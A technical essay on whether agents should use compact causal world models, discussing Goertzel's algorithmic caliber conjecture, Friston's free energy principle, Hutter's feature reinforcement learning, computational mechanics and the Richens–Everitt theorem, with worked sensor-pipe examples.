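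Tadaki proves these results rigorously, but Goertzel draws on a separate section, a physical argument that Tadaki calls informal. In it, Tadaki treats a computer as a receiver that decodes a stream of bits into programs, and assumes that the bits come from fair coin tosses. *A statistical mechanical interpretation of algorithmic information theory III* (Tadaki, 2009) extends the analogy to composite systems, but still defines its quantities from the set of programs that halt, with no reference to a system's path through time.

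The two cases in the analogy also differ in scale. Ebtekar and Hutter consider two programming languages so different that translating between them takes 12 gigabytes, far more than any practical interpreter they know of. Choosing one language over the other would change the entropy of a physical system by less than a trillionth of a joule per kelvin, which is negligible for anything large enough to see. But an agent with 1,000 snapshots of the pipe is comparing models whose total length is about 5,400 bits, which is shorter than even a one-kilobyte interpreter.

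### The conjecture

Goertzel proposes dropping the fair-coin assumption and letting the incoming bits depend on one another. He describes the result as maximum caliber "with algorithmic information in the place of Shannon entropy". This approach requires technical assumptions, such as that the agent's knowledge takes the form of expected values. He then conjectures that the processes with the highest algorithmic caliber are those whose graphs of states and transitions satisfy the algorithmic Markov condition. If so, an agent that has to guess which program produced its observations should guess one of these processes.

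Goertzel gives no formula for algorithmic caliber, and the natural candidates lead to different results. One is the average length of the shortest program that prints a path, when the program is given a description of the process that doesn't count toward its length. Ebtekar and Hutter cite a proof by the physicist Wojciech Zurek that this average equals ordinary entropy, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the process. With this definition, the theorem of Ge and colleagues applies with almost no further argument. But it yields an ordinary Markov process, and the derivation doesn't use the algorithmic Markov condition.

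The other candidate requires the program to print the path without extra information. A machine that always replays the same recording of 1,000 readings, with pair frequencies of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, has an ordinary caliber of zero, since only one path is possible. But if the recording is as irregular as those frequencies permit, the shortest program that prints it takes about 700 bits, close to the figure for a typical path of the Markov chain. Maximising this length would therefore hardly distinguish the machine from a Markov process.

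Goertzel posted the paper in May 2020 and wrote that nobody seemed to have derived such results for algorithmic caliber. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation. Ebtekar and Hutter do prove theorems about algorithmic entropy, including a version of the second law of thermodynamics. However, they assume that the system is a Markov process when its fine-grained states are grouped into coarser ones, which is the kind of structure that Goertzel hopes to derive. They call it an open problem to say when this assumption is approximately true.

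### Advice for perception, action and thought

Goertzel makes four recommendations that depend on some version of the conjecture being proved. The first, about perception, is that a mind should model its environment as an algorithmic process that satisfies the condition and fits its observations.

To act, the mind should follow a plan that is also a causal network. Each node pairs a context with an action, and an arrow from one node to another means that doing the first action in its context implies doing the second in its own context. For example, "sensor 4 is on and sensor 5 is off, so inspect sensor 5" might lead to "the inspection finds a broken contact, so replace it". Among the plans most likely to achieve its goals, the mind should choose the simplest.

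Goertzel regards much of thinking as a mind perceiving and acting on its own store of knowledge, so the same advice applies there. A mind should also build causal networks of itself and of other agents. It can model its own past behaviour and then keep acting in line with that model, which Goertzel considers meaningful activity even when it serves no particular goal.

The argument applies best to the advice about perception, because an agent has incomplete information about its surroundings and needs a way to fill the gaps. But the agent decides what goes into a plan, and maximising the plan's entropy would mean acting at random. Missing information is therefore not a reason to give plans a causal structure, though there may be other good reasons, such as making plans easier to repair when one step fails.

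An agent can correctly identify the most probable model and still make a bad decision by acting on it alone. Suppose the agent thinks the pipe is sound with probability 0.9 and cracked with probability 0.1. Raising the pressure earns 1 if the pipe is sound and loses 20 if it is cracked. If the agent acts on the most probable model, it will raise the pressure, for an expected result of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. Leaving the pressure alone would earn 0. AIXI avoids this mistake by averaging over all the models that fit its observations.

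Goertzel's own principle of action selection, from earlier in the same paper, would avoid it too. Under this principle, the agent takes the action whose predicted distribution over paths is closest to the distribution implied by its goals. A 10% chance of a burst pipe would be far from anything the owner wants. The principle uses the whole distribution, so the agent doesn't have to settle on one model or use an algorithmic Markov network.

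Goertzel calls his principle "rough-and-ready" and attaches several caveats to it. Real minds can only approximate these networks, and he suggests that they do so partly through "cognitive synergy", in which different learning methods help one another when they get stuck. He mentions the hypergraph in his OpenCog software as an example of a more compact way to store the networks. The link between caliber and the Markov condition holds only if the process has limited memory or follows rules that don't change over time.

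Goertzel hypothesises that for agents that communicate and share a physical environment, as humans do, learning approximate causal networks explains the vast majority of perceptions and actions, and a high percentage of thinking. The paper gives no data to support this.

### Simple rules and complex worlds

Goertzel's 2021 survey states the idea with more confidence, saying that an algorithmic Markov process "turns out to be the most rational hypothesis" for inferring structure from data. He adds that if we studied the choices of an agent like AIXItl over time, we would find it implicitly assuming that the world is often roughly built this way. He proves neither claim in the survey, and nobody could run AIXItl for long enough to check the second.

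Goertzel does offer the intuition that processes can be independent in more ways than they can be dependent in any particular way. This is true of records. If sensors 1 and 2 are each on half the time, about 2^2,000 pairs of 1,000-reading records are possible, but the sensors match 90% of the time in only about 2^1,470 of them. However, this count favours independence only if the agent treats all records as equally likely, which an agent with a simplicity prior doesn't. Bennett's case for weak hypotheses has a similar limit, because it assumes that all tasks are equally likely.

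Goertzel notes the puzzling result that an agent that starts with a preference for simplicity ends up favouring worlds that are, in a sense, as complex as its observations allow. He replies that simplicity enters first, in determining how much information one thing contains about another, because we measure this by the shortest route between them. Complexity enters later, when we use that measure to survey all the worlds that fit the observations. He believes that most of these worlds lie close to the algorithmic Markov network.

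This answer works well for the single sensor. The rule "stay the same with probability 0.8" takes about 8 bits to describe, while a typical history of 1,000 readings takes 722. A simple rule can produce complex histories, so preferring both is not contradictory.

The timer is harder to accommodate, because its rule and its history are both short. An agent with a simplicity prior that remembers the actual readings will soon discover the rule. On the timer's output, the Markov chain loses 0.722 bits per reading and the timer's program loses none, so even if the program is 20 bits longer, it overtakes the chain after 28 readings. But an agent that keeps only pair frequencies and maximises caliber will never discover the rule. The two principles agree only if the agent's constraints include every regularity that a short program could use, and most of learning consists of finding those regularities.

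### States, paths and Friston's free energy

Goertzel contrasts his proposal with the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which also uses ideas from physics to describe minds. According to Friston, organisms keep themselves intact by minimising variational free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise of what they sense. They can do this by improving their models of the world or by acting to make what they sense less surprising, which Friston calls active inference.

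Goertzel accepts the part about perception but finds it unadventurous, since it amounts to looking for the most probable model given the data. He objects more strongly to the part about action. Taken literally, it implies that intelligent creatures seek out simple, predictable situations, whereas people also seek novelty and challenge. He also complains that Friston's theory is "too much about states and not enough about paths".

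The difference matters when two paths end in the same state. One repair crew shuts off the water, replaces sensor 5 and turns the water back on. Another floods the basement, replaces the sensor and pumps the basement dry. Both crews leave the pipe in the same state, but the owner cares which one does the repair.

Friston's side has a reply, much of which Goertzel himself quotes from a 2018 paper by Kirchhoff, Friston and colleagues. The paper distinguishes mere active inference from an adaptive kind, in which a creature compares courses of action by the free energy it expects under each. A course of action extends over time, so it is already much like a path. Considering expected surprise also gives a creature some reason to explore, because testing an unfamiliar sensor may produce a surprise today but prevent several later. This explains curiosity about useful things better than it explains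 interest in activities with no practical use, such as crosswords.

Goertzel answers that the theory should evaluate whole paths, but still describes creatures as working towards states with low free energy. Yet he grants that his own rule for choosing actions is also a kind of free energy minimisation, only over collections of paths, so the two positions are closer than his criticism suggests. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) goes further and uses maximum caliber to connect Friston's principle with integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. Goertzel's later work has also moved closer to Friston's tradition. *ActPC-Chem* (2024), one of his designs for artificial general intelligence, builds on predictive coding, in which a system learns by correcting its prediction errors.

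He also argues that both theories are limited. Any physical system, intelligent or not, takes each path with a probability that depends on that path's free energy, so a theory has to include goals to explain anything specific to minds.

### What a completed proof would have to show

A proof would need a formula for algorithmic caliber that has a finite maximum and doesn't reward a machine for replaying an irregular recording. It would also have to specify the statistics the agent starts with, since the timer example shows how much depends on them. Any unspecified constants would have to be smaller than the differences in caliber between the processes being compared.

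The proof would then have to show that the winning process satisfies the algorithmic Markov condition on a graph with few arrows. Any process satisfies the condition on a complete graph, so a theorem that allowed complete graphs would not establish that the model is compact.

To justify the word "causal", it would have to cover interventions too. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on ethical reasoning in language models, defines a measure that could help. The algorithmic causal complexity of a model M is the length of the shortest program that gives the same result as M for every admissible intervention:

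K_C(M) = min { |p| : U(p, i) = M(i) for every admissible intervention i }

Here U is a universal machine that runs program p on intervention i. This measure is uncomputable, like ordinary Kolmogorov complexity. It rules out the loop that reprints old snapshots of the pipe, but not code that lacks a separate part for each sensor. Janzing and Schölkopf get separate parts by postulating that the mechanisms share no information, and Goertzel would have to derive that postulate or adopt it.

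All of this would establish only what an agent should believe. To turn it into advice for an agent with limited resources, the proof would also need to bound the reward the agent loses by using an approximate network, and compare using that network with other uses of the same time and memory.

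## Making the network small enough to use

A correct causal model can be too large for an agent to store or too slow for it to use. Goertzel recommends approximate, compact networks but doesn't say what to leave out. The agent has to decide which variables to keep, how much history to remember, which states to treat as the same and which links to drop.

### Leaving variables out

The agent could keep only sensors 1, 4, 7 and 10 of the pipe in its model. Each of these after the first matches the previous one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.756. The smaller chain needs 7 numbers instead of 19, and it still gives exact answers about interventions on the sensors it includes. If the engineer forces sensor 4 on, both chains give a probability of 0.631 that sensor 10 is on. The only questions the agent can no longer answer are those about the other six sensors.

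The smaller chain is a causal abstraction of the larger one, which means that intervening and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then intervening. In 2019, Sander Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Joseph Halpern extended the idea to abstractions that are only approximately right. One measure of the error is the largest gap between the two models' predictions over all the interventions that matter. For example, if the links alternate between matching with probability 0.85 and 0.95, and the agent uses 0.9 for all of them, its predictions about forcing a single sensor are off by at most 0.05.

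Merging two variables into one is riskier. Suppose the agent records only how many of sensors 5 and 6 are on, and the engineer forces exactly one of them to be on. Sensor 7 is then on with probability 0.9 if she chose sensor 6 and 0.1 if she chose sensor 5, but the merged variable doesn't distinguish these cases.

The agent also needs a rule for translating between the detailed world and the simple model, and that rule takes up memory too. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025), shows that if the rule can be as complicated as we like, any neural network counts as an implementation of any algorithm, under fairly mild assumptions. The theorem is about interpreting neural networks, but an agent's world model could likewise look tiny only because the translation rule contains all the detail.

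### Merging histories

An agent's full history grows with every reading and never repeats, so the agent can't learn much by waiting for it to recur. *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (Hutter, 2008) gives the agent a feature map, a function that turns each history into one of a limited number of states. In chess, the map could keep the current position and discard the moves that led to it. The agent then treats the states as a Markov process that its actions influence.

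To choose between maps, Hutter adds up two code lengths:

cost of a map = bits for the states, given the actions + bits for the rewards, given the states and actions

The code length for n independent symbols of m kinds is n times the entropy per symbol, plus ½ (m − 1) log₂ n bits to encode how common each kind is. Hutter applies this formula separately to the states that follow each combination of state and action, and to the rewards received in each state.

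A map with a single state needs no bits to encode the states but doesn't help predict rewards. A map that keeps everything produces states that never repeat, so the agent can't estimate probabilities. Unlike ordinary description length, the code length used to score a map doesn't include the observations, so the agent can ignore details that don't help it predict rewards. Hutter points out that small differences between images don't matter to a driver but matter a great deal to someone deciding whether a painting is an original or a copy.

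In his worked example, the agent watches a fair coin that shows 0 or 1, and its reward is twice the previous toss plus the current one. His formulas give these costs for 1,000 tosses:

| Tosses remembered | Bits for states and rewards | Bits for the probabilities | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,000 | 15 | 2,015 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 36 | 2,036 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 96 | 1,096 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 279 | 1,279 |

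Remembering two tosses is best, as it should be. But remembering one is worse than remembering none, because the 1,000 bits it saves in describing the rewards are used up in describing the states. An agent that improves its map one step at a time could therefore get stuck remembering none. Hutter's search splits or merges states at random, and sometimes accepts a change that increases the total number of bits. After 1,000 tosses, though, it would accept the step from remembering none to remembering one only about once in two million tries. *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) instead uses parallel tempering, which runs several searches at once, some of which accept bad steps more readily.

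### Averaging over many memories

An agent can average over many maps instead of choosing one. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) does this with context-tree weighting, producing a version of AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer.

A context tree sorts histories by their most recent bits. Each leaf stands for one recent pattern, such as "on, then off", and stores how many times "off" (a) and "on" (b) came next. It gives "on" a probability of (b + ½) / (a + b + 1) of coming next. Each tree has a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length of a code for its shape. The code uses one bit for every branching point and one for every leaf that stops short of the maximum depth.

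Suppose a sensor reads off, on, off, on, off, and each prediction can use at most the previous reading. There are two possible trees, one with no memory and one with a memory of one reading, and they start with equal weights. The first reading serves only as context. The tree without memory gives the other four readings a probability of 3/128, and the tree with memory gives them 9/64, which is six times as much. The tree with memory now has 6/7 of the weight, and the weighted average of their predictions gives "on" a probability of 0.79 for the next reading.

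The agent can average over all 458,330 trees with a maximum depth of five without going through them one by one. At each branching point, it adds half the probability from that point's own counts to half the product of the results from the two branches below. The result at the root is exactly the weighted average over all the trees. Each new bit affects only one path from root to leaf, so the agent updates only the six points on that path.

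To use this method for decisions, the agent includes its actions in the history without trying to predict them, and keeps a separate tree for each bit of its observations and rewards. It then simulates many possible futures, concentrating on the actions that look most promising. If the world depends only on a fixed number of recent steps, its rules don't change, and the trees are deep enough, the expected total squared error of the predictions grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of steps.

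The paper tests the agent on nine tasks. For eight of them, it reports what the agent needed to perform almost as well as possible:

| Task | Steps of experience | Search time per action | Average reward per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
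| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

Most of these tasks hide something from the agent. In the cheese maze, a mouse sees only the walls around it, so different cells can look the same. In the tiger task, there is gold behind one door and a tiger behind the other. The agent can listen for the tiger before choosing, but what it hears is right only 85% of the time. In the extended version, the agent must also stand up before it can open a door, and listening works only while it is sitting.

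The agent did at least as well as two earlier learning methods, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever the paper compared them. But it needed a lot of experience. In Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, the agent took five million steps to approach an average of 1/18 (about 0.056) per round, the best possible result against an opponent who plays perfectly.

The ninth task was a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. The paper says it would be unrealistic to expect the method to cope with real images or sound, because a tree of limited depth models them poorly.

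A single well-chosen tree can do nearly as well as an average over every tree. *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* found trees with 39 states for the tiger task and 43 for the cheese maze. In the maze, after the first 5,000 steps, its agent did only marginally worse than the averaging agent.

These agents predict the effects of their own actions, so they have world models, but their trees contain no causal graph. The size of the trees depends on the order in which the bits arrive. If the agent reads the ten sensors in order along the pipe, each sensor's tree needs only the latest bit, and the ten trees have 19 leaves in total. If the order is scrambled, the useful bit could be nine places back. A tree that always reaches it must branch on every bit in between and needs 512 leaves, whereas a causal network can link the two sensors directly.

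### The smallest memory that loses nothing

Computational mechanics, a theory of patterns in random processes, gives an exact account of how much of its past an agent must remember to predict as well as possible. Two pasts belong to the same group if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. *Computational Mechanics* calls these groups causal states. The states and the probabilities of moving between them make up a model called an ε-machine.

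The states are optimal because knowing which group the past belongs to is as useful for prediction as knowing the whole past, and no summary can do better. They are also minimal because, according to *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025), they store less information than the states of any other optimal model. The amount of information they store is their entropy, called statistical complexity.

| Process | Causal states | Statistical complexity | Uncertainty of the next reading |
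| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Sensor that stays the same with probability 0.8 | 2 | 1 bit | 0.722 bits |
| Timer, five readings on and five off | 10 | 3.32 bits | 0 bits |

A record of coin tosses has high Kolmogorov complexity, but predicting the next toss takes no memory. Predicting the timer takes the most memory, because the agent must know how far through its cycle the timer is.

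The minimality theorem covers only models that lose no predictive power, and some processes have infinitely many causal states. An agent that can remember only the timer's last reading is left with 0.722 bits of uncertainty per reading. *Computational Mechanics* discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that some patterns allow a large reduction in complexity for a small loss of accuracy. But the theorem doesn't specify how much accuracy an agent should give up.

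The word "causal" is also weaker here than in "causal network". *Computational Mechanics* uses the idea in what it calls "an extremely weak sense", in which one kind of event reliably follows another. *Causal blankets* (2020) says that causal states are guaranteed to support claims about what would have happened otherwise only if the agent observes the whole system. If there is a hidden cause, like the pump that trips sensors 3 and 8, a reading can help determine the causal state without affecting what happens next.

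The ε-transducer is a more useful version for an agent that acts. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) describes it as the smallest optimal model for predicting an output process from an input process. If the input is the agent's own actions, and nothing hidden influences its choices, the model predicts what those actions will cause. It has one set of states for the whole system and no separate part for each mechanism, so it still isn't a network.

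### What a link must save

*Feature Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Hutter, 2008) applies Hutter's cost function to models whose state is a list of separate features. The next value of each feature depends on the action and on a few parent features. The agent looks for the features and links with the lowest total cost.

Hutter's example is a vacuum robot in a house with two rooms, where a room becomes dirty again three days after cleaning. The state records which room the robot is in and how many days ago it cleaned each room, counting up to three, so there are 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 states. With three possible actions, a table of transitions needs 96 × 31 = 2,976 numbers. The network needs only 150, because each room's count depends only on its own previous value, the robot's location and the action. Recording only "clean" or "dirty" would make the network even smaller, but it isn't enough because the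 robot can't see when the other room gets dirty.

Every extra binary parent doubles the number of cases the agent must learn for that feature. Hutter therefore expects the number of parents in the best network to grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of observations, n. He also suggests a quick test that checks one possible parent at a time. The agent keeps a link if knowing the parent shortens the description of the feature by more than (log₂ n) / (2n) bits per observation. With 1,000 observations, the total saving must exceed ½ × log₂ 1,000, or about 5 bits.

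Suppose there are two links, each between a pair of signals that are on half the time. Each link's saving per observation is 1 minus the entropy of whether its two signals agree.

| How often the signals agree | Saving over 1,000 observations | Bits to state the link | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 278 bits | 5 | keep |
| 51% | 0.3 bits | 5 | drop |

With 1,000 observations, a link improves the description enough to justify its added complexity when the signals agree about 54% of the time. Dropping the weaker link, whose signals agree 51% of the time, is reasonable if the agent only wants a good description. In samples of this size, two unrelated signals would be at least one percentage point away from 50% agreement more than half the time. If the 51% agreement is real, the link will justify its complexity after about 25,000 observations.

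### When the shortest model is the wrong one

Suppose the agent has to send water through one of two gates at every step, earning 1,000 for the correct gate and losing 1,000 for the wrong one. The weaker link connects a warning light to the correct gate, and the light really does indicate that gate 51% of the time. An agent that follows the light earns an average of 0.51 × 1,000 − 0.49 × 1,000 = 20 per step, while an agent without the link can only guess and earns nothing on average. The shortest model drops this link and keeps the stronger one, even if the stronger one connects two signals that have no effect on reward.

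After 1,000 observations, the agent has only slight evidence that the light helps it choose a gate. But if looking at the light takes no effort, using that evidence is still better than choosing without any.

Hutter's cost includes the rewards, but it still drops the weaker link because the size of the rewards doesn't affect how it ranks models. In his simpler model, the rewards are labels, so a gain of 1,000 takes no more bits to describe than a gain of 1. In the network version, multiplying every reward by 1,000 adds the same number of bits to every candidate model, so their order stays the same. Either way, the link saves about 0.3 bits.

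Hutter also thinks his criterion probably penalises large state spaces too heavily, because it counts the bits for the states when the agent ultimately cares only about rewards. He offers a second formula that counts bits only for the rewards and the model, but leaves open whether minimising it is the right aim. He also notes that extra links can make it easier to estimate how good each state is, but the agent has no incentive to add them unless the formula it minimises includes those estimates.

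A more direct solution is to judge a model by the decisions it leads to. In 2020, Christopher Grimm and colleagues introduced the term "value equivalence" for this. We choose a set of policies and a set of functions v that estimate the future reward available from each state. A model is value equivalent to the real environment if, for all of them, it gives the right answer for

expected value of (reward now + γ × v(next state))

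Here γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. The model can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect this quantity. At the gates, it must include the link to the warning light, but it can leave out the stronger link.

The same idea applies to merging histories. According to *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014), the traditional rule is to keep whatever makes the future predictable. The paper shows that an agent can also merge histories with different futures, as long as each action is worth about the same in all of those histories.

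Value equivalence is a serious alternative to the compact causal network, because a value-equivalent model can leave out far more when the set of goals is fixed. This advantage shrinks as goals are added, since fewer models are value equivalent for a larger set of policies and functions, until only a fully accurate model is. And if the owner of the gates later asks about the two unrewarded signals, an agent with the smaller model can't answer.

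### Using only part of the network

An agent with enough memory can keep the whole network and save time by using only the part relevant to the question. Thomas Icard and Noah Goodman proposed this in 2015 as an answer to the causal frame problem, the problem of how a reasoner finds the relevant causal knowledge without going through everything it knows. Their approach belongs to resource-rational analysis, which Benthall and Lujan describe as adding to the agent's utility function a penalty for using mental resources. The best submodel is the one with the highest value after subtracting the penalty for using it, even if a larger one would answer more accurately.

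Suppose the agent scores 1 point for correctly guessing the state of sensor 10, and it has seen that a sensor d links upstream is on. If it ignores that observation, it is right half the time. Following the links from that sensor to sensor 10 raises its chance of being right by 0.5 × 0.8^d. If following each link takes effort equivalent to 0.01 points, using a sensor five links away adds 0.164 points on average for 0.05 of effort, so it is worth doing. Using sensor 1, which is nine links away, adds only 0.067 for 0.09 of effort, so an agent that has seen only sensor 1 should ignore it and guess.

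To make that comparison, we had to work out the answer from the full chain, which is the effort the agent is trying to avoid. *The Causal Frame Problem* (2017) reports that Icard and Goodman acknowledge taking a "god's eye" view. They define the best submodel but give no procedure for finding it. They also describe a case, a long series of hidden states seen through noisy readings, where the relevant submodel is infinitely large, so an agent that tried to gather everything relevant before reasoning would never begin to reason.

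*The Causal Frame Problem* proposes that the agent gather variables and reason about them at the same time. The agent begins with the variables in the question and adds their neighbours step by step. In the pipe example, it would start at sensor 10 and work upstream, and it could stop when the next link no longer seemed worth the effort.

### Short models that are slow to use

Even a small model can take a very long time to use. In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every network would also quickly solve a huge class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

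We can see why by building one of these puzzles as a network with 100 switches, each on with probability 0.5, and 400 tests. Each test depends on three of the switches and fails for one combination of their settings. An alarm sounds if every test passes. If we combine the test results two at a time, the network needs only about 5,000 numbers. But the probability of the alarm is above zero only if some combination of all 100 switch settings passes every test, and there are about 10³⁰ combinations. No variable has more than three parents, so a preference for few parents doesn't prevent the problem.

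Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too, so accepting rough answers doesn't always help. For any fixed error limit below 0.5, no fast method can guarantee to estimate the probability of something, given what the agent has observed, within that limit on every network, unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly.

Even when the network is small, the exact policy for choosing the best actions can be too large to store. Hutter notes that the best policy for a structured environment usually doesn't share the environment's structure. A network of 30 on/off features may be short, but it describes about a billion states, and the best action can depend on all the features together. He mentions approximating a state's value by adding up a contribution from each feature, though the usual algorithms aren't guaranteed to find the best such approximation.

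This is the strongest computational objection to the claim that compact causal models are best. A compact model is of little use to an agent short of time if every question takes years to answer. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, first presented in 1987, Horvitz (2013) warns that this difficulty arises in practice, because medical problems often need networks in which two variables are connected by more than one path, and those networks are the hard ones to compute with. He concludes that an approximation or a rule of thumb can be more useful than a complete analysis when delay is harmful. For instance, a doctor in intensive care may do better with a fair answer now than with a perfect one in an hour.

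One option is to use only graphs that allow fast inference. On a tree, where there is only one path between any two variables, the time for exact inference grows in proportion to the number of variables. Hutter mentions a method that finds a good tree in time proportional to the cube of the number of features, and he hopes that better features can make up for the restricted graph. The agent may also be able to handle a few extra links. If sensors 3 and 8 share a power supply that is either working or not, the agent can work along the pipe once for each case and average the results. Each additional shared supply doubles the number of passes, so ten would require 1,024.

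The hardness results also matter less for predicting the effects of actions than for diagnosing faults. To estimate what happens when the engineer forces a sensor on, the agent can simulate the network 2,500 times with that sensor fixed. The share of runs in which another sensor comes on will usually be within 0.02 of the true probability, however complex the graph is. Working backwards from an observation is much harder, because the agent must discard every simulation that doesn't match what it saw. If the observation occurs once in a million runs, the agent needs about 2.5 billion simulations to get the same accuracy.

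An agent can also learn to do the inference by simulating many cases from the causal network and training a neural network on them to go straight from observations to answers. The training takes a long time, but each answer is then fast. The proofs still apply, so the learned method must fail on some networks or questions, and it is most reliable on cases like those in its training. The neural network also takes up memory, possibly far more than the causal network.

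Other storage formats also trade memory for time. The list of 180 answers about the pipe is one example. Another is an arithmetic circuit, a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications that replaces the network and answers a question in one pass. The circuit stays small for networks close to a tree, but it can become too large to store for badly tangled ones. An agent with spare memory could store the answers to its most frequent or urgent questions and keep the causal network for the rest. But each time the engineer repaired a sensor, the agent would have to recalculate every stored answer that depends on that sensor.

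## Whether a capable agent could do without such a model

The methods in the previous section all assume that the agent keeps some world model. But an agent could learn which actions work without modelling why. If it could become highly capable that way, a compact causal model would be only one option among many. Several theorems limit this possibility by showing that, if an agent performs well enough, an observer could work out a model of the environment from its behaviour.

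### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator observes a system's state and chooses a response, and the two together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as good if it minimized the entropy of the outcomes, making them as predictable as possible.

Suppose water flows into a tank at a high rate half the time and at a low rate otherwise. The regulator can keep the level steady by opening a drain when the inflow is high and closing it when the inflow is low. If it always does this, the level never changes and the entropy is zero. If it tosses a coin whenever the inflow is high, the tank overflows a quarter of the time and the entropy rises to 0.81 bits. Conant and Ashby proved, under fairly strong assumptions, that such randomness never helps, so there is always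 a best regulator that gives one fixed response to each state. They interpreted this mapping from states to responses as a model.

This mapping is much less than a world model, because it lists what to do in each state but doesn't predict what any action would cause. It can also be trivial. If the regulator can shut off the water supply and leave the tank empty, always doing so also makes the entropy zero. A regulator that ignores the inflow then counts as perfect, even if the owner wanted a full tank. Richens and colleagues make the same objection, that a constant policy can satisfy the theorem, and cite a 2021 discussion of it by John Wentworth.

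To prove that an agent has a real model of the world, researchers need stronger assumptions about what it can do. They have tried assuming that it can cope with changes to its environment, and that it can achieve many different goals.

### Reading a causal network from an agent's choices

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a thermostat whose output someone has connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and makes it colder. An agent that kept the room comfortable however someone rewired it would need to keep track of what each device does. Richens and Everitt turned this intuition into a theorem in 2024. Its main assumptions are as follows:

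- The environment is a causal network whose variables include every common cause, though the agent need not observe them all.
- The agent makes a decision that affects its score but none of the variables that the score depends on.
- No single decision is best in every state of the environment.
- The observer knows which variables exist and how the score depends on them.
- The agent has low regret under every intervention in a large family, and someone tells it which intervention is in force.

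Telling the agent about the intervention makes its task easier, so anything it needs to know for this task it also needs to know when it isn't told. The family includes local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables. Each sensor on the pipe can be left alone, forced on, forced off or flipped, so the ten sensors have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. The family also includes hiding some of the agent's observations and choosing between interventions at random with known probabilities.

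Suppose the agent scores 1 for correctly guessing whether sensor 6 is on, and 0 otherwise. It sees none of the sensors. An observer who doesn't know how sensor 6 depends on sensor 5 can find out in four steps:

1. Have the engineer force sensor 5 on. The agent guesses "on", because sensor 6 will then be on with probability 0.9.
2. Find an intervention that makes the opposite guess correct, such as forcing sensor 6 off.
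3. Mix the two. With probability q the engineer forces sensor 5 on, and otherwise she forces sensor 6 off. The agent knows q but not which of these happened.
4. Vary q and find the point where the agent's guess switches.

Sensor 6 is on with probability 0.9q, so a perfect agent switches when 0.9q = 0.5, or q ≈ 0.556. The observer divides 0.5 by 0.556 to recover the 0.9. To find the other probability, 0.1, the observer mixes two interventions, forcing sensor 5 off and forcing sensor 6 on.

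The observer can then work out the earlier links in the chain. If the engineer forces sensor 4 on, the agent's switching point shows that sensor 6 is on with probability 0.82. Let x be the probability that sensor 5 is on in this case. Then 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.82, so x is 0.9. To check whether sensor 3 also has an arrow straight to sensor 5, the engineer fixes sensor 4 and changes sensor 3. The agent's switching point does not change, so there is no such arrow.

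Continuing this way, the observer recovers the arrows among the first six sensors and 11 of the chain's 19 numbers. The observer learns nothing about sensors 7 to 10, because those sensors don't affect the score. Surprisingly, though, guesses about one sensor are enough to work out the links between five others that the agent never sees.

The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes exact coincidences. For example, a worn pump might make the flow more variable without changing its average. If the agent's score depends only on the average, the wear never affects the agent's decisions, so an observer can't detect the wear from those decisions.

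### How regret limits the accuracy of the network

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also prove a version of the result for agents whose regret is at most δ. The observer then recovers an approximate network, and for small δ the error in the network's probabilities grows in proportion to δ.

If the agent may lose up to 0.05 per guess compared with a perfect agent, it can switch anywhere between q = 0.528 and q = 0.583. The observer's estimate of the 0.9 could then be anything from 0.86 to 0.95. Halving the permitted loss narrows this range to 0.88 to 0.92.

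But the constant of proportionality can be large for distant causes. The link between sensors 1 and 2 affects sensor 6 only through four more noisy links. An error of 0.05 in the probability for sensor 6 therefore becomes an error of about 0.12 in the estimate for that link, even if the observer knows all the others exactly. The observer misses some weak links altogether because it can't distinguish them from mistakes by the agent. An agent that had dropped those links to save memory could still satisfy the theorem.

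Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a two-way decision and two hidden on/off variables. They measured how often the recovered arrows were wrong and how far off the recovered probabilities were as the permitted regret varied, and compared the results with random guessing. The test is a useful check that the procedure works with imperfect agents. But a network of two variables has at most one arrow, so the test shows little about how many queries a network of realistic size would need.

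They also prove the converse, the sufficiency theorem introduced earlier: an approximately correct causal network determines a low-regret policy for any score that depends on the network's variables, including scores the agent has never encountered. Together, these theorems mean that low-regret policies for the whole family of interventions contain the same information as an approximate causal network. The two results don't show that an agent with the policies can easily convert them into the network.

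The result also limits what an agent can learn by watching. Passive snapshots can't distinguish the true chain from the reversed one, so no learning method can guarantee low regret under all these interventions from snapshots alone. The agent needs more information, such as interventions or an assumption about how mechanisms differ from one another.

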